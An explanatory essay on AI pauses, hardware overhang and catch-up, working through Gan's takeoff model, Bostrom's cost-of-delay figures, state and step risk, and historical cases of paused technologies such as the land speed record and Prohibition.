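# Catch-up and Hardware Overhang After an AI Pause: Effects on the Cost and Danger of Delay

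## What overhang, catch-up and the cost of delay mean

An AI pause is a period in which a rule or agreement stops work on making the most capable AI systems stronger. A slowdown reduces that work without stopping it. People who want a pause mostly want it for safety, so that researchers have time to learn how to control existing systems before anyone builds stronger ones. Whether that time would be worth the delay depends a good deal on what happens after the pause ends.

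If every leading AI developer stopped work for twelve months, chip factories would keep running and would be shipping better chips by the end of the year. When work resumed, would AI development be a year behind where it would have been without the pause?

A one-year pause might delay AI development by less than a year. Developers train and run AI models on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to power them. The compute used in training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and the economist Li Gan (2026) extrapolates that rate in a model of regulated AI development in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If compute kept growing at that rate during the pause, developers would have four times as much when they resumed. Growth would probably be slower, since part of the historical growth came from bigger budgets, and investors might spend less on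 an industry under a ban. But any sizeable increase could let developers progress faster after the pause than they would have from the same starting level without it, which is called catch-up. Suppose a twelve-month pause causes a capability that was due in month 20 to arrive in month 28. The net delay is eight months, and the four months recovered through catch-up are the offset.

### The cost of delay

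The cost of delay is the good a capability would have done during the time it is late. It therefore depends on the net delay, not the length of the pause.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day, from disease, ageing and other causes, as a harm of going without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). At that rate, about 62 million people would die during a net delay of twelve months and about 41 million during one of eight months. By this reckoning, even four months of catch-up would save about 21 million lives.

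Getting superintelligence a day earlier saves a day's deaths only if the launch succeeds and superintelligence delivers rejuvenation medicine. A one-in-five chance that it kills everyone instead would cut the expected saving by a fifth, and the expected harm from that catastrophe would still have to be subtracted. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's mortality at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07 percent a year. Someone with that constant risk can expect to live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years, compared with about 40 for the average person today. Among eight billion people, 0.07 percent a year is still around 15,000 deaths a day, so the saving is nearer 155,000 than 170,000, unless superintelligence also prevents accidents and other deaths unrelated to age, as Bostrom thinks it could.

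Slow clinical trials and other delays in getting medicine to people undermine the figure only if the world can use the pause to shorten them. If treatment takes five years to spread after launch, whenever the launch happens, then launching a day later still means people get treatment a day later.

A more important limit is that the figure applies only to superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level generality would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then reach a global scale. If a pause could delay such systems by a year without delaying superintelligence, it would cause few deaths by this count. It would still cause other losses, such as the services that an AI company's customers go without, which Gan measures.

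### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

AI progress relies on compute, algorithms (the methods for training and running models), data, skilled people, and the money to pay for them. How much catch-up to expect depends on which of these keep growing during a pause, and that depends on exactly what the pause forbids.

When writers on overhang discuss a pause, they most often mean a cap on the size of training runs. A cap forbids the largest uses of compute but leaves companies free to make chips, collect data and test new algorithms on a small scale. A halt to deployment alone is weaker still, since developers can keep training models in private and learning from them. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a much broader ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes it, the ban would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure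 behind it and research into better algorithms, so far fewer chips and algorithmic advances would accumulate during the pause.

The inputs to AI progress feed one another, so a cap on training runs could also slow the growth of inputs outside its legal scope. *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, lists some of these feedback loops. AI products earn revenue that pays for more compute, and impressive models attract investors and researchers. Users generate data by using the models, and the models help with research. Developers also learn from experience, so a training run of 10^28 operations would go better for a developer who had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A cap could also speed up algorithmic progress for a while, if researchers who may not train bigger models work on better algorithms instead, though Stein-Perlman doubts that people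 and money shift so easily.

### Three meanings of "overhang"

The term "hardware overhang" comes from an argument about late software, and originally had nothing to do with pauses. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, asked what would follow if programming turned out to be harder than getting enough computing power for human-level AI. Sandberg summarizes the argument in his blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the limiting factor, the first human-level AI will run on about the biggest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for a second copy. If software is the limiting factor, computers will keep improving past the point where they could run such an AI. When researchers finally work out the software, they will have a "hardware overhang" and can immediately run many copies, or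 faster and larger ones. Sandberg concludes that an early arrival would be gradual and a late one abrupt. By May 2011 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was making the same point, in remarks quoted in the blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), that every year without the algorithm makes the overhang bigger.

Bostrom took up the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and later writers usually return to his usage. He wrote that when human-level software appears, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. He also described a content overhang, meaning ready-made material such as the internet that a new system could absorb, and an algorithm overhang of improvements that people have already designed, which he thought less likely. Fast progress in chips makes a hardware overhang more probable, he explained, because programmers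 spend less time at each level of hardware and so are less likely to find the right approach at the lowest level where it could have worked. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term in the same sense. In these accounts, the software arrives late because it is hard to write, not because anyone has forbidden its development.

In the debate about pauses, an overhang is the gap between the capabilities AI has and those that developers could quickly reach if a restriction were lifted. It is called a hardware overhang when it comes from unused compute, and an algorithmic overhang when it comes from methods that developers know about but aren't allowed to apply at full scale. Stein-Perlman suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute. If a cap holds the largest runs to 10^26 operations when developers could otherwise manage 10^28, the overhang is two factors of ten, provided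 they could make that jump quickly and would get a correspondingly better model. The gap leads to rapid progress only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it.

Other writers use "overhang" to mean the number of copies of a finished model that its own training hardware can run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), a forum post by devrandom, estimates this number for Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 chips. One such chip could produce about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second when running the model, and devrandom allows 40 tokens a second for each copy. The cluster could therefore run 24,000 × 2,000 / 40 copies, or 1.2 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6 percent of one company's compute.

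This gap would exist even without a pause or a delay in software, because training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, though a pause could widen the gap by letting the stock of chips grow. So we can infer very little from devrandom's million copies about how far capabilities would jump at the end of a pause. The confusion is common enough that Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), asked people to avoid the term or define it each time. When he asked friends what it meant, their answers differed, and the most popular was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless, because a very small amount of hardware would be enough with good enough methods.

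### Two simple models of what happens next

How much an overhang created by policy matters depends on how progress behaves when work resumes. Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models. In one, there is an underlying curve of progress, and a developer who has paused catches up to it. In the other, progress resumes where it stopped, at the old rate, so a pause delays progress by exactly the length of the pause.

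Suppose capability normally rises by one point a month, starting from zero, and a pause covers the first twelve months. When the pause ends, developers are still at zero instead of at 12 points. If they take three months to catch up to the level they would have reached without the pause, they have to get to 15 points by month 15. That means gaining five points a month, five times the normal speed. If progress instead resumes at the old rate, they gain one point a month.

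| Capability level | Arrival without a pause | Arrival with a return to the old curve | Arrival with resumption at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | month 6 | about month 13 | month 18 |
| 15 points | month 15 | month 15 | month 27 |
| 24 points | month 24 | month 24 | month 36 |

If progress returns to the old curve, the 24-point system arrives on time, so catch-up offsets the full twelve-month delay. The 6-point system is still seven months late because it was due in the middle of the pause, before catch-up could begin. Catch-up therefore reduces delay most for capabilities that were still far off when the pause began. If progress instead resumes at the old rate, no system's delay is offset, but there is no sprint either.

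The two models correspond to different views of where progress comes from. If it comes mostly from chips and from methods that spread and improve whether or not a particular developer is working, a developer who pauses for a year loses little. If it comes from doing the work in order, with developers learning from each training run what they need for the next, the developer loses the full year. To tell the two models apart, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker the result would have been if someone had done a training run the size of GPT-4's in 2018, five years before OpenAI released GPT-4. The weaker the result, the more it would suggest that methods and experience mattered rather than compute. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models, without claiming to know where, and that feedback loops among the inputs make a full return to the old curve less realistic. Where progress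 comes from also determines whether a leading company that pauses alone gives up its lead or can quickly recover it.

### State risk, step risk and how hazards add up

Progress at five times the usual speed for three months would reduce the cost of delay, but critics of pauses see a danger in it. We need a distinction that Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* to say what kind of danger it is.

A state risk comes with being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. In Bostrom's example, the longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Asteroids are a state risk for humanity. A step risk comes with making a transition, and has no simple relation to how long the transition takes. Someone crossing a minefield does not halve the risk by running twice as fast. Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence might be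 a step risk that depended mainly on how well people had prepared.

Gan applies both ideas to AI in a month-by-month model, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. State risk builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk builds up with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. During a pause, step risk stops building up but state risk continues to.

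To add such risks together, Gan works with hazards. A monthly hazard is the chance that the catastrophe happens this month, given that it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H).

With a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if nothing went wrong earlier. This difference matters mainly when the risk is large. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. That corresponds to an H of 1.386, and halving the hazard throughout would lower the probability to 50 percent rather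 than 37.5 percent.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much risk waiting adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the whole climb to superintelligence carries a step hazard of 0.5, or a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. A twelve-month pause with a state hazard of 0.002 a month adds 0.024, which raises the chance to about 41 percent. To break even on risk, the safety work done in that year has to reduce the step hazard by about 5 percent. Catch-up then lowers the total risk slightly, because developers who climb faster spend fewer months exposed at each level on the way. It can only lower the risk here because Gan's step hazard doesn't depend on speed. People who fear an overhang would dispute that assumption, because they think hurried steps are more dangerous.

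## The case that catch-up lowers the cost of a pause

Catch-up should make the losses from a pause smaller than its length suggests. This argument would be useful to anyone who wants a pause but worries about those losses, yet it mostly appears as a premise in arguments about other things.

Gan comes closest to saying outright that catch-up lowers the cost of a pause. An appendix to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a formula for how much a pause delays the completion of AI development. The delay is always shorter than the pause, because compute keeps growing while developers wait. But Gan uses the result to study risk, and doesn't argue from it that catch-up lowers this cost.

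### Faster now, slower later

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) uses the same reasoning in reverse in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Critics complained that RLHF brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. He replied in part that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress only temporarily. People would have kept underestimating what AI could do, and progress would have sped up abruptly once they found out. He argued that holding back the growth of training runs should likewise lead to faster growth later, from a lower level of spending. He thought these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down.

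He was discussing the safety benefits, but if catch-up erases most of the extra time, it also erases most of the delay. Defending the post against critics, he guessed that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring later milestones forward by only about half a year, because investment, better chips, training researchers and building products all take time too. By the same reasoning, a one-year setback would delay AI by about six months.

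In a later post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano made a similar point about language model agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. He argued that if such agents are weak only because few people have invested in them, their weakness is "dry tinder". Investment will surge as the incentives grow, and developers will quickly make the easy improvements. He acknowledged that progress also depends partly on "serial time", work that must happen in sequence however much money is available.

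This argument may only partly carry over to a legal pause. Christiano was discussing restraint by a few safety-minded researchers while everyone else carried on, and he expected catch-up to come largely from attention and money arriving late. During a legal pause, investors would already know what AI can do. They would be waiting for permission, and some might put their money elsewhere. In Gan's model, catch-up comes from chips instead, so it needs a separate defence.

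Other writers treat the possibility of catch-up as a drawback of pausing. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggests that if we knew catch-up would follow a pause, it might be better not to pause and to hope for smooth progress. Catch-up after a pause would give safety researchers less time to work with the most advanced models, and society less time to get used to each level of capability. Bostrom lists a compute or algorithm overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, in addition to delaying AI's benefits.

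An overhang may be dangerous, but one large enough to cause explosive progress would also shorten the delay. Anyone who claims that a twelve-month pause would both delay the benefits of AI by twelve months and cause explosive progress afterwards is using two different estimates of catch-up. We need a model of how compute affects progress to estimate how much shorter the delay might be.

### Gan's model of the takeoff period

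Gan models the takeoff period. Capability, F, is 0 when AI automates software engineering and 1 when AI beats top human experts at almost everything. In between, it rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. xK is the compute spent on research into stronger AI, and in Gan's scenario the share x is one half. The exponent ε determines how much faster research goes with more compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so four times the compute doubles the speed. The last term, φ(F), represents the help AI models give to AI research. It grows as the models improve, and by the end of the takeoff period the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the beginning.

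Research capacity, (xK)^ε, therefore doubles every twelve months. At full speed (without regulation), the takeoff period lasts 18 months. In that time, compute grows eightfold and research capacity grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. With the tenfold help from AI models, research ends up about 28 times as fast as it began. Capability doesn't pass the halfway mark until month 15.

Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not estimates. The 18-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and the square root and tenfold speed-up are illustrative. The six-month doubling is the historical trend in training compute, but K also covers experiments and serving customers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support for applying the trend beyond training. It reconstructs OpenAI's spending on research compute, partly from the company's tax filings, and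 finds that the total for training and experiments also appears to have grown exponentially.

Gan's equation doesn't include human researchers. If progress also depends on how many good researchers there are, and more chips don't make them work much faster, then catch-up would be weaker than the model implies. The model also leaves out ideas that researchers have during the pause and test when it ends, which would make catch-up stronger.

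### The catch-up equation

Dividing both sides of Gan's equation by φ(F) puts capability on one side and research capacity on the other:

dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt.

The left side depends only on which capability levels developers are passing through, so getting from one level to the next takes a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity, whenever developers do the work. AI's help with AI research speeds up progress throughout, but at any given level that help is the same with or without a pause, so it drops out of the comparison.

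Let γ be the growth rate of research capacity, which is ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. If we set research capacity to 1 at the start of the takeoff period, it is e^(γt) after t months. The amount that builds up between month a and month b is then

(e^(γb) − e^(γa))/γ.

Now suppose a pause starts in month z and lasts δ months. A capability that was due in month t_0 arrives in month t_p instead. Without the pause, developers would have done the remaining research for it between month z and month t_0. With the pause, they do it between month z + δ and month t_p. It is the same amount of research, so

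e^(γt_p) − e^(γ(z+δ)) = e^(γt_0) − e^(γz).

Rearranging this gives the catch-up equation:

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt_0) + C, where C = e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1).

C is proportional to the research that developers would have done during the pause. They still have to do that research afterwards, but by then they have more compute.

If a twelve-month pause begins at the start of the takeoff period, e^(γδ) is 2, because research capacity doubles in twelve months, and C is 1. Without the pause, the takeoff period would have ended in month 18, when e^(γt_0) is 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, which research capacity reaches in month 23.2. The takeoff period therefore ends 5.2 months late, so catch-up offsets 6.8 months of the pause.

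Calculating how long the missed work takes to make up gives the same answer. Developers can do as much research between month 18 and month 23.2 as they would have done in months 0 to 12, because their research capacity is, on average, more than twice as large in the later period.

Catch-up is strongest right after the pause. Developers resume with four times the compute they had when they stopped, so they advance twice as fast as they would have from the same level without a pause. By the end of the takeoff period, the speedup has shrunk to about 35 percent. Progress gets closer to the old curve but never quite rejoins it, so the result falls between the two simple models AI Impacts described, in which progress either returns fully to the old curve or resumes at the old rate.

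### How late the takeoff period would end

The 5.2-month figure is Gan's own. The other rows in the table below are calculations from the same model with one input changed at a time. They are implications of the model, not forecasts.

| Pause and assumptions | Takeoff period ends | Net delay | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, at the start | month 23.2 | 5.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 12 months, from month 12 | month 27.3 | 9.3 months | 2.7 months |
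| 24 months, at the start | month 30.5 | 12.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 36 months, at the start | month 39.6 | 21.6 months | 14.4 months |
| 12 months, at the start; compute grows half as fast during the pause | month 26.4 | 8.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 12 months, at the start; compute does not grow during the pause | month 30 | 12 months | none |
| 12 months, at the start; research speed proportional to compute | month 20.8 | 2.8 months | 9.2 months |

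The growth of compute during the pause matters most. If it stops altogether, developers resume where they left off and the pause delays progress by its full length, even though compute starts growing again afterwards. If compute doubles once during the year instead of twice, research capacity is only 1.41 times as large when work resumes, and the offset falls from 6.8 months to 3.6. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, but a ban on the industry's most valuable product could easily slow that growth.

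The exponent also matters a good deal. If research speed were proportional to compute, research capacity would quadruple during the pause and developers would resume four times as fast, assuming they could use all the new chips well at once. The square root allows for diminishing returns, but neither version accounts for the experience developers would miss during the pause.

Catch-up also depends on how long takeoff would last without a pause, since a longer takeoff leaves more time to catch up. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this length have medians of between 9 and 18 months, with a long tail of slower cases. If takeoff would last 9 months, a twelve-month pause at the start would delay its end by 8.1 months. If it would last 36 months, the slow case that Gan considers, the delay would be 2.0 months. So people who expect AI to improve very fast once it can do its own research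 should expect less catch-up after a given pause, at least in months.

Finally, catch-up happens only if developers spend the extra compute on it. Gan points out that a developer could instead progress at the old pace with a smaller share of its compute and use the rest for safety research, in which case everything would arrive late by the full length of the pause.

The base case is close to Christiano's guess that about half of a one-year change in the pace of progress would disappear later. This agreement is weak evidence, because Christiano was guessing, mostly about investment, and Gan's result comes from chosen inputs about chips. Within the table's range of assumptions, a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period could cause a lasting delay of anywhere from about three months to the full year.

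### Two limits on the offset

Developers can't finish before the pause ends, however much compute has piled up. In any model, catch-up can therefore save at most the time the remaining development would have taken. A pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period can have an offset of at most 18 months, and a pause that starts in month 12 can have one of at most six.

Long pauses approach this limit. After a 36-month pause, developers in Gan's model get through the takeoff period in 3.6 months instead of 18. This offsets 14.4 months of the pause and leaves little time to save, so almost every further month of pause adds a full month of delay. Counting from the start of the takeoff period, the first year of a pause adds 5.2 months of net delay, the second adds 7.3 and the third adds 9.0. A pause of several decades would cause a net delay of nearly its full length, and catch-up would hardly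 affect the case for or against it.

The limit also explains why later pauses cause more delay. The first month of a pause adds about a third of a month of delay if the pause begins at the start of the takeoff period, about 0.7 of a month if it begins at month 12, and a full month if it begins at the end. Bostrom favours a pause at the end in many of his scenarios. Developers would move quickly until they had AI ready to deploy, then wait a few months or years while safety researchers studied the finished system. No development would then remain to speed up, so he is right to count every month of waiting in full.

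The case for pausing early because catch-up reduces the total delay holds only if safety researchers can learn enough from weaker systems. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the real system to work on. Christiano also expects most effective safety work to happen when AI is much closer to being dangerous. If he is right that a year gained now means half a year lost later, and a month of safety work is worth twice as much then, the pause gains nothing for safety. In Gan's base scenario, researchers can learn enough from weaker systems, because what they learn from early models protects just as well against later ones.

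The other limit concerns what arrives first. A capability that developers were just about to reach when the pause began is late by the full length of the pause, since they have had no time to catch up. The delay then shrinks for each later capability. With a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, Gan's equation gives these dates:

| Due without a pause | Arrives after the pause | Net delay |
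|---|---|---|
| just after month 0 | just after month 12 | 12 months |
| month 6 | month 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| month 12 | month 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| month 18 | month 23.2 | 5.2 months |

The 5.2-month delay therefore applies only to people who care about when the last capability in the takeoff period arrives. A hospital waiting for the next model is delayed by the whole year. So is a government worried that a rival will overtake its companies, because the rival could pull ahead at any level of capability. For this reason, Gan measures a pause by its longest delay, which catch-up doesn't shorten at all.

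### From months to lives

If all the medical benefits of AI arrived at once at the end of the takeoff period and ended all of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, a twelve-month pause without catch-up would lead to about 62 million deaths. If catch-up cut the net delay to 5.2 months, the toll would fall to about 27 million, or 35 million fewer deaths.

The 27 million are people who would have been cured in month 18 but die before the cure arrives in month 23.2. They don't include people who die during the pause, in the first twelve months, because in this scenario nobody is due to be cured before month 18 and those people would have died anyway. Without catch-up, the cure would arrive in month 30, and the toll would also include everyone who died between months 23.2 and 30.

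The same conversion gives very different savings in other cases. Without catch-up, 62 million lives would be lost in each case. With catch-up, the loss would be about 43 million if compute grew half as fast during the pause, about 14 million if research speed were proportional to compute, and about 48 million if the pause began in month 12.

All these figures are based on the assumption that superintelligence starts saving lives when the takeoff period ends. AI that beats top experts might still need some time to become capable of that. Suppose superintelligence would have come in month 24 without a pause, and that Gan's equation still holds after month 18. The delay would then be 3.9 months, and about 20 million lives would be lost because of it. All these numbers also depend on superintelligence arriving safely.

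### Benefits that arrive along the way

Catch-up can stop a pause from causing further losses, but it can't undo earlier ones. Suppose an AI system due in month 3 would have found a drug that saves 1,000 people a month. By Gan's equation, a twelve-month pause at the start would delay that system until month 13.6, so about 10,600 people would die who would otherwise have lived. If developers later returned fully to the old curve, subsequent systems would arrive on time and the pause would cause no new deaths, but it would still have caused those 10,600.

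The total loss is therefore the sum of each benefit multiplied by its own delay. If a fifth of the reduction in deaths comes from a system due at the start of the takeoff period and the rest comes at the end, the first part is 12 months late and the rest is 5.2 months late. The weighted average delay is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 5.2, or about 6.6 months, which raises the loss from 27 million lives to about 34 million. In the base case, no capability in the takeoff period is less than 5.2 or more than 12 months late, so the total stays between 27 million and 62 million lives however the benefits are divided.

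Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level generality would contribute much to medicine. If he is right, the total would be near the bottom of that range, because early systems would account for few of the lives saved around the end of an 18-month takeoff period.

The estimated loss of life also falls if the pause exempts medical AI. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) argues that only a narrow part of AI is deeply dangerous, namely AI that improves AI and closely related work such as chip design. A pause could forbid that work and still allow specialised systems for biology, materials science or mathematics. Companies might even move compute and staff into those fields. The essay offers a guess, without experimental evidence, that spending a whole frontier model's budget of compute and data on biology would make it 10 to 100 times more capable in that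 field. In the example above, if the fifth of the benefit that comes early arrived on schedule, the average delay would fall to 4.2 months and about 22 million lives would be lost.

*Many Benefits* admits that such a pause would be harder to enforce than a simple limit on compute. Inspectors would have to track the data and tasks used in large training runs, and companies could claim that training a model on AI research helps it with biology. The essay also predicts that medical progress would eventually fall behind, because more general AI would have helped with medicine too. If trials are as slow as Bostrom thinks, an exemption for medical AI wouldn't save many lives during a one-year pause. The exemption would matter more in a longer pause, when catch-up would offset less of the delay.

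Better medicine would also lower the risk of dying during each month of waiting. Bostrom imagines that we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. For a pause that long, falling death rates would matter far more than catch-up, because catch-up can never save more time than the remaining development would have taken.

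People also lose non-medical services, but growing compute helps them even before the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, customers normally get 45 percent of a developer's compute. If they get all of it during the pause, the model implies that their services are at first worth about 50 percent more than they would be without a pause, and still 6 percent more after twelve months, even though the AI hasn't improved. Their losses begin when development resumes and half of the compute goes back to research. By month 18, their services are worth about 60 percent less than they would have been without a pause. Over the 23 months until developers reach the end of the takeoff period, customers lose more than a quarter of the total value on balance, because the losses after the pause far outweigh the gains during it.

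## The case that a paused technology does not catch up

In Gan's model, developers make up none of the time lost to a pause if compute stops growing while they wait. Some writers on AI safety think a pause would have roughly this effect, because it would hold back the chips, methods and people that progress depends on. Developers would then resume at their old speed or slower, so a twelve-month pause would delay AI by about twelve months.

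People who want a pause can use this view to answer the objection that an overhang would make it dangerous, but they must then accept a higher estimate of the deaths a pause would cause. A year's pause would lead to about 62 million deaths by Bostrom's count of daily deaths, compared with 27 million in Gan's base case.

A pause without catch-up can still add risk. Gan shows that a pause does nothing but add risk if compute doesn't grow and nobody learns anything useful in the meantime. The step risk is the same, but people are exposed to the existing models for longer. Safety research then has to offset all of the added risk, because development after the pause takes as long as it would have without one.

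Research might even be slower after a pause than before it. Suppose investors lose interest during a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and a developer resumes with half the compute it had. If compute then doubles every six months as before, by Gan's equation research initially runs at about 71 percent of its old speed. The takeoff period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18 and ends in month 34.1. The net delay is 16.1 months, about four months longer than the pause, and the death toll by Bostrom's count rises to about 83 million.

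### Lower demand and work that must happen in order

The forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023 and published in 2024, argues that catch-up would be weak. It divides the inputs to AI progress into hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes tools for managing huge training runs and enough very smart people working on the same problem in one place. Leading developers create much of the demand for all of these. If they can't train bigger models, chipmakers will spend less on research and new factories, investors will put less into AI research, and fewer people will enter the field.

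On this view, a sharp spike in progress after a pause is more plausible if the pause held back only one input while the others grew as usual, because developers would then need to restore only that input. If every input has fallen behind, they face several shortages at once when they resume.

The other half of the argument is that many steps have to happen in order. For example, developers learn from one training run how to do a bigger one. Stein-Perlman adds, in his essay for AI Impacts, that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or worth using, only at larger scales. Researchers under a cap couldn't find all of these with small experiments, however long they had.

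Even a modest amount of work that extra chips can't speed up limits a sprint. Suppose a stage of development normally takes twelve months, including four months of such work. If new compute doubles the speed of everything else, the stage takes 4 + 8/2 = 8 months, instead of the six it would take if all the work went twice as fast. If new compute makes everything else ten times as fast, the stage still takes 4.8 months. Gan's equation doesn't include these fixed steps, so it will overstate catch-up to the extent that they matter.

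Critics of pausing often expect the most useful safety research to happen in the last year or two before superintelligence. A pause shortens that period only if the overhang lets developers get through it much faster, in months instead of years. The post also expresses doubt that they could. Gan's base case falls in between, with a twelve-month pause shortening the takeoff period from 18 months to 11.2. Safety researchers lose nearly seven months with the new models but gain twelve with the old ones.

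Several commenters on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* thought that inputs would keep growing. One imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, making compute 64 times cheaper. The commenter multiplied this by an equal gain from algorithms and by eight for bigger budgets, and concluded that the first training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times larger. This looks too high. Training compute, including the effect of bigger budgets, has historically grown about fourfold a year, or 64 times in three years, while the commenter's figures for chips and budgets alone imply growth of 512 times. The post's author objected instead that the commenter had treated Nvidia's plans as independent of what its customers will buy.

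But AI developers share the chip market with other buyers, and they use chips to run models as well as to train them. Under a cap on training runs, companies could keep serving existing models to more customers, which would require more chips. One commenter guessed that a pause limited to the largest models would leave 90 percent of the overhang problem in place. Another thought that people would stop entering the field only if a pause had lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue. The same commenter thought existing commitments would delay any cuts to chip research by a few years.

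These are guesses too, but they suggest that the post describes some pauses much better than others. A ten-year ban on all AI research would probably greatly reduce every input to AI progress, while a one-year cap on training runs would end before most investors, students and chip designers had changed their plans. The post takes the chip shortage of 2023 as a sign that manufacturers are cautious even in a boom, and would be more so after losing their largest customers. But a shortage also leaves a backlog of unfilled orders, so a short pause might only shorten that backlog.

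### A survey of other technologies

If paused technologies tend to catch up, there should be historical examples. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) looked for them in a survey for AI Impacts, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, and summarised his answer as "No."

He searched several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of sudden jumps in progress has 21 case studies, mostly with records of the best performance to date. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found that pattern, he checked the cause. He counted it as overhang only if the pause came from outside the technology, for instance from a war or a law, and the rapid growth came from inputs that had improved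 in the meantime. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

The nearest match was the land speed record, the highest speed anyone has driven over a kilometre or a mile. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little progress until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and the record rose quickly for two years. It didn't quite reach the trendline of the 1920s and 1930s before progress stalled again.

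Heninger pointed out that the record involved little money and had little strategic importance. Even the most expensive cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars. With a more important technology, he thought, someone might have found a jet engine sooner, and progress would have been smoother. That reasoning applies less well to a legal pause, because developers aren't allowed to move early however much they stand to gain.

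Of the technologies Heninger examined, optical fibre had the graph that looked most like an overhang. Its capacity, measured as bandwidth times distance, followed a steady trend, stalled because of engineering difficulties, then rose quickly back to the trend and stayed on it for at least another decade. Most new generations of fibre needed one big design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger jump. Particle accelerators have a similar history. Each design reached diminishing returns, and progress sped up when physicists invented another. Heninger counted neither case because neither shows what happens when an outside authority stops work on a technology that could have advanced.

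Alcohol is one of the few products that a government has banned and then allowed again. During Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, manufacturing became much more efficient and producers abroad kept making alcohol, so American producers should have been able to resume at a lower cost. Heninger couldn't find comparable cost figures from before and after, so he looked at consumption instead. It was lower after Prohibition than before, which he took as a sign that costs had not dropped sharply. This is weak evidence, because Prohibition ended during the Depression, when Americans had less to spend on drink.

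His other two cases are about what people do or expect when a restriction loosens. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later. Some of the guidelines have since been dropped, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974. Heninger used the case to show that a ban rarely ends completely, but he didn't compare the speed of research before and after.

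Nuclear power was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Its advocates say that looser rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to their earlier level. If they believed in overhang, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect costs to fall by a factor of a million. Heninger conceded that the trend might not have lasted even without the tighter rules. Nobody has lifted the rules, so the case is evidence only of what advocates expect. And if nuclear plants got cheaper because engineers learned from building them, no improvements would have accumulated while they weren't building.

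### Why catch-up might be rare

Heninger offers three explanations, which he calls more speculative than the survey. One is that bans tend to last or be replaced by new restrictions, so there is seldom a point at which all restrictions end.

Another reason is that many emerging technologies aren't yet profitable and depend on hype to attract investors. Even a temporary ban gives investors reason to doubt that the technology is the next big thing, and they can move their money quickly. Talent is slower to leave, but if people expect a ban to last more than a few years, students choose other careers and some researchers leave. Winning them back takes longer than raising new money.

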